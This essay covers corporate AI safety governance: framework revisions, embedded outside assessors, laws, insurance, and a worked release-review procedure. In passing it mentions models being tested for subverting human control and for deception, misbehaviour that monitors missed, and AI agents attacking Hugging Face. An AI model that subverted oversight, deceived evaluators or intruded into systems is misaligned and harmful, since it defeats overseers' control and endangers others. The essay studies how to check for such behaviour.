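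In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and made its commitment to hold back dangerous models depend more on competition. Under the May 2025 version, it promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, except if a rival was about to build such a model without equivalent protection. Under the revised policy, Anthropic's promise to delay a model that could transform AI research applies only while the company is clearly ahead of its rivals.

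A well-calibrated executive could have made this change, because the old rule might have made the world more dangerous if a pause only handed the lead to a less careful company. An executive who overrated Anthropic's safeguards could have made the same change for the same stated reason, and no regulator had to approve it. A company could make such revisions easier to judge by applying the old and new rules to its last ten releases and publishing any decisions that differ.

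The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* did not specify safeguards for models with "Critical" capabilities, because OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking, and it released the model two days later. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

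Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards instead of taking them from an existing standard. OpenAI had responded to this gap in August by announcing that it would adopt new safeguards, update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. Still, people who write a safety standard for a finished model know how strict it can be before it delays the release. NASA's engineers were in a similar position when they set a time limit for turbine blades that had already cracked.

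Developers sometimes hold models back. OpenAI pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1 in late September after security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). A written threshold for holding a model back is most useful when executives don't have such worries.

### Outside assessors

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. They have company equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, it wants assessors to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio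 and the consulting firm Accenture.

A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour that the company's monitors may have missed in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The other two assessors published their terms in detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

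| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Main question | How risky the company's models and practices are | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
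| Company's power over publication | Can require some redactions | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions, and no results about models used only inside OpenAI may appear |
| What the assessor can disclose about limits | That redactions occurred and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

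*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. The redactions can still be extensive, as they were in the November study of AI's effect on Anthropic's research. But METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing readers which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The same access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates. Its public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its private report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement, though not false, made the company sound more certain than it was. Nobody without access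 to private records could have distinguished this from overprecision.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised outside researchers. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access.

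The rule about internal models keeps some of the most important findings from the public, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model. But Transluce will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes directly to it, so the committee will get some information that executives haven't filtered.

Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an OpenAI employee gave Apollo a warning like the one David Lochridge gave about OceanGate's submersible, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise.

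According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's assessment, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models would act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. An executive could wrongly treat an inconclusive report as reassuring. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault. If assessors with full access would find the fault 80% of the time, a report that finds no fault lowers the chance to about 5%. If assessors with limited access would find it only 30% of the time, the same report lowers the chance only to about 15%.

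Among tested safeguards, a bank's risk officer is the closest to an assessor at an AI developer. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with strong, independent risk management fared better in the 2008 crisis, though cautious banks may have chosen stronger officers. An assessor is more independent of the chief executive than a risk officer but can't stop anything, so her influence depends on persuading the company, its board or the public. There is some evidence that such persuasion works. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR expected the company to update the public version along lines the two had already discussed.

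### Laws and pledges

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover internal use of their models. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a release earns $1 billion, a single $1 million fine would take 0.1% of the gain, so an executive who expected to be caught violating the framework would still have a financial reason to go ahead.

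A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises may lead them to promise less. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's rules. Not For Private Gain points out that this framework lacks the *Preparedness Framework*'s commitment to stop development at the Critical level and mostly covers models released to outsiders. The group warns that the legal penalties apply to this newer, weaker document.

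The EU gives developers less freedom to set their own standard. They can show they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The AI Office can then object to the framework's contents as well as to a company's failure to follow it. Whether this restrains an overconfident executive will depend on how closely the AI Office examines her estimates.

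These rules partly resemble the American law that required companies to include mine-safety records in their financial reports, after which injuries and citations fell. But that law made mine owners publish counts of what had gone wrong, while a framework contains promises, which an AI developer can formally keep even as its safeguards fail more and more often.

Developers signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, a voluntary pledge, in September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors a month before the standards to audit against are set.

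The accord most resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also relied on internal controls and outside auditors, but the Act had legal penalties and limited what else auditors could sell to their clients. At OpenAI, the distinction between auditor and supplier is already unclear. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling the accord, so a company can apparently keep the pledge while deciding how much its assessors see.

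### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation under which developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The legislation would also require risk assessments and let the government block risky training.

A compulsory wait would stop an overprecise executive from skipping tests she expects to learn nothing from. She could still waste the time, so the rule would work best if it also required staff to use the model under close monitoring and look for faults.

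The benefit of waiting depends on how quickly faults appear. Suppose a model has a serious fault that has the same chance of surfacing on each day of monitored use. If such faults take 90 days to surface on average, a 60-day wait would reveal 49% of them and a 90-day wait 63%. If they take a year on average, the figures fall to 15% and 22%. The slower rate is plausible, since one of Anthropic's unauthorised intrusions went unnoticed for about seven months and the gap in its bioweapon filters lasted eleven.

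No study has tested such a wait on overconfident executives. The closest precedent is the halt in recombinant DNA research before the Asilomar meeting, but scientists agreed to that halt without knowing how long it would last. A fixed wait is easier to plan around, but it would give developers a reason to argue that their next model is not "much stronger" than the last. Someone outside the company would have to decide whether it is.

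### Insurance

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers could reduce the risk of AI catastrophes, partly by correcting founders' optimism. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

The argument starts with why a developer might take too little care. It can't pay for a very large disaster, so it has no financial reason to worry about losses beyond its own assets. Competition pushes it to hurry, and its founders may be overconfident. Insurance can make this worse through moral hazard, because a company that has passed on its losses has less reason to avoid them. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect. An insurer can charge riskier companies more, make them pay part of any loss, inspect them, or refuse to cover those that don't meet its conditions.

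Suppose a law required a developer to have $20 billion of insurance cover before a release that would earn it $1 billion. The chief executive puts the chance of a disaster that would use all the cover at 0.1%, so she thinks the insurance is worth $20 million. The insurer puts the chance at 1% and charges at least $200 million. She thinks the price is far too high, but she has to pay it or persuade the insurer with evidence. If the insurer put the chance above 5%, the premium would exceed the $1 billion she expected the release to earn.

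The example also shows why Trout favours making the insurance compulsory. An executive who underestimates the risk tenfold will think correctly priced cover costs ten times too much, so the companies that most need an insurer's opinion are the least likely to buy cover. A premium has an advantage over liability here, because an executive has to pay it even if she is certain nothing will go wrong.

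Insurers can be overconfident too, and if several compete for a developer's business, the one that most underestimates the risk will offer the lowest price and win. Critics of regulation by insurance have documented insurers that underpriced risks to gain customers, and others that encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information. Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. Under this proposal, the law would bar a developer from setting up its own insurer.

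A mutual insurer would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety, because members would share one another's losses. But if the whole industry underrates a danger, an insurer it owns may too. Pricing is also difficult without a record of past catastrophes, and outsiders would still bear any harm above the coverage limit. Trout doesn't expect a suitable market to form without government intervention.

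### A worked release review

None of these safeguards requires an executive to state a probability that someone later checks. A developer could easily add this requirement to its release meetings. The following example is hypothetical.

A company is about to release a new model. Its board has decided in advance to accept at most a 2% chance of a serious incident within six months. The board has also defined a serious incident, for example as an outsider getting dangerous help that the safeguards should have blocked, or a model breaking into someone else's system.

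Two days before the meeting, the chief executive and seven members of staff each send the board's secretary a private estimate. They also list what they don't know and, as a premortem, the most likely reasons for a failure, since both exercises seem to reduce overconfidence. The secretary reveals all the estimates at the same time so that nobody can adjust theirs to match the chief executive's. The chief executive's estimate is 1%, and the median of the others is 6%.

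Someone outside the project has chosen 40 comparable releases from across the industry without looking at how they turned out. Three caused serious incidents, a rate of 7.5%. The 95% confidence interval is wide because the sample is small, running from about 3% to 20%, but it excludes the chief executive's estimate of 1%. If the true rate were 1%, three or more incidents in 40 releases would occur only about 0.75% of the time.

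That does not mean there is a 0.75% chance that she is right. Her model may be safer than the other 40, and the group should ask why she thinks so. If she relies on general experience, the group can ask how much she would need to keep the estimate below the 2% limit. If she is as sure of her 1% as if she had seen one incident in 100 earlier releases, adding the 40 gives four incidents in 140, or 2.9%, which is still above the limit. To stay below it, she would need evidence worth more than 220 comparable releases, which she can't have.

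She has a better argument if she can point to a particular safeguard. She says a new monitor would have prevented two of the three incidents. The outside assessors recreate both and find that the monitor blocks each about 70% of the time. The expected number of incidents in the 40 releases falls from 3 to 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, or 4% of releases. Even a perfect monitor would leave one incident, or 2.5%, so the company also has to address the cause of the third. The staff also have to ask whether the new model could fail in ways the older ones couldn't, because otherwise every adjustment would lower the estimate.

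At 4%, the company doesn't release the model. It could fix the remaining weakness and repeat the review, or give the model to a small group of vetted customers if the board sets a separate limit for that.

The company also needs a rule for when people still disagree. Suppose the head of safety, the chair of the board's safety committee and the lead outside assessor judge independently, and each objects to 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

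| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three can stop a release | 94% | 27% |
| Two of the three must agree | 65% | 3% |

If any one of three people can stop a release, the most worried person decides, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. This rule is sensible for a short delay, because a month's lost sales usually matter much less than a serious incident. After 30 days, the safety committee could vote on whether to continue the delay and record its reasons. The chief executive could stop a release at any time but could not overrule the committee. Having three people who could object would help much less if all three relied on the same faulty test.

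OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has the authority it would need under this procedure. For Anthropic to adopt it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to give up their final say.

The secretary scores the estimates six months after each release. Suppose the chief executive keeps answering 1%, the staff median stays at 6% and the true rate is 7.5%. Her average Brier score will be 0.074, against 0.070 for the staff. The gap is small because incidents are rare. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily. Her average would be 0.35 and the staff's 0.27. Lower is better on both scores.

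Even so, there is a 21% chance that 20 releases will pass without an incident, and she will then look like the best forecaster in the company. The secretary should therefore also score forecasts about more frequent events, such as whether testers will get past a safeguard within a week. The company could use the same method for models it holds back by asking everyone to predict what the extra tests will find.
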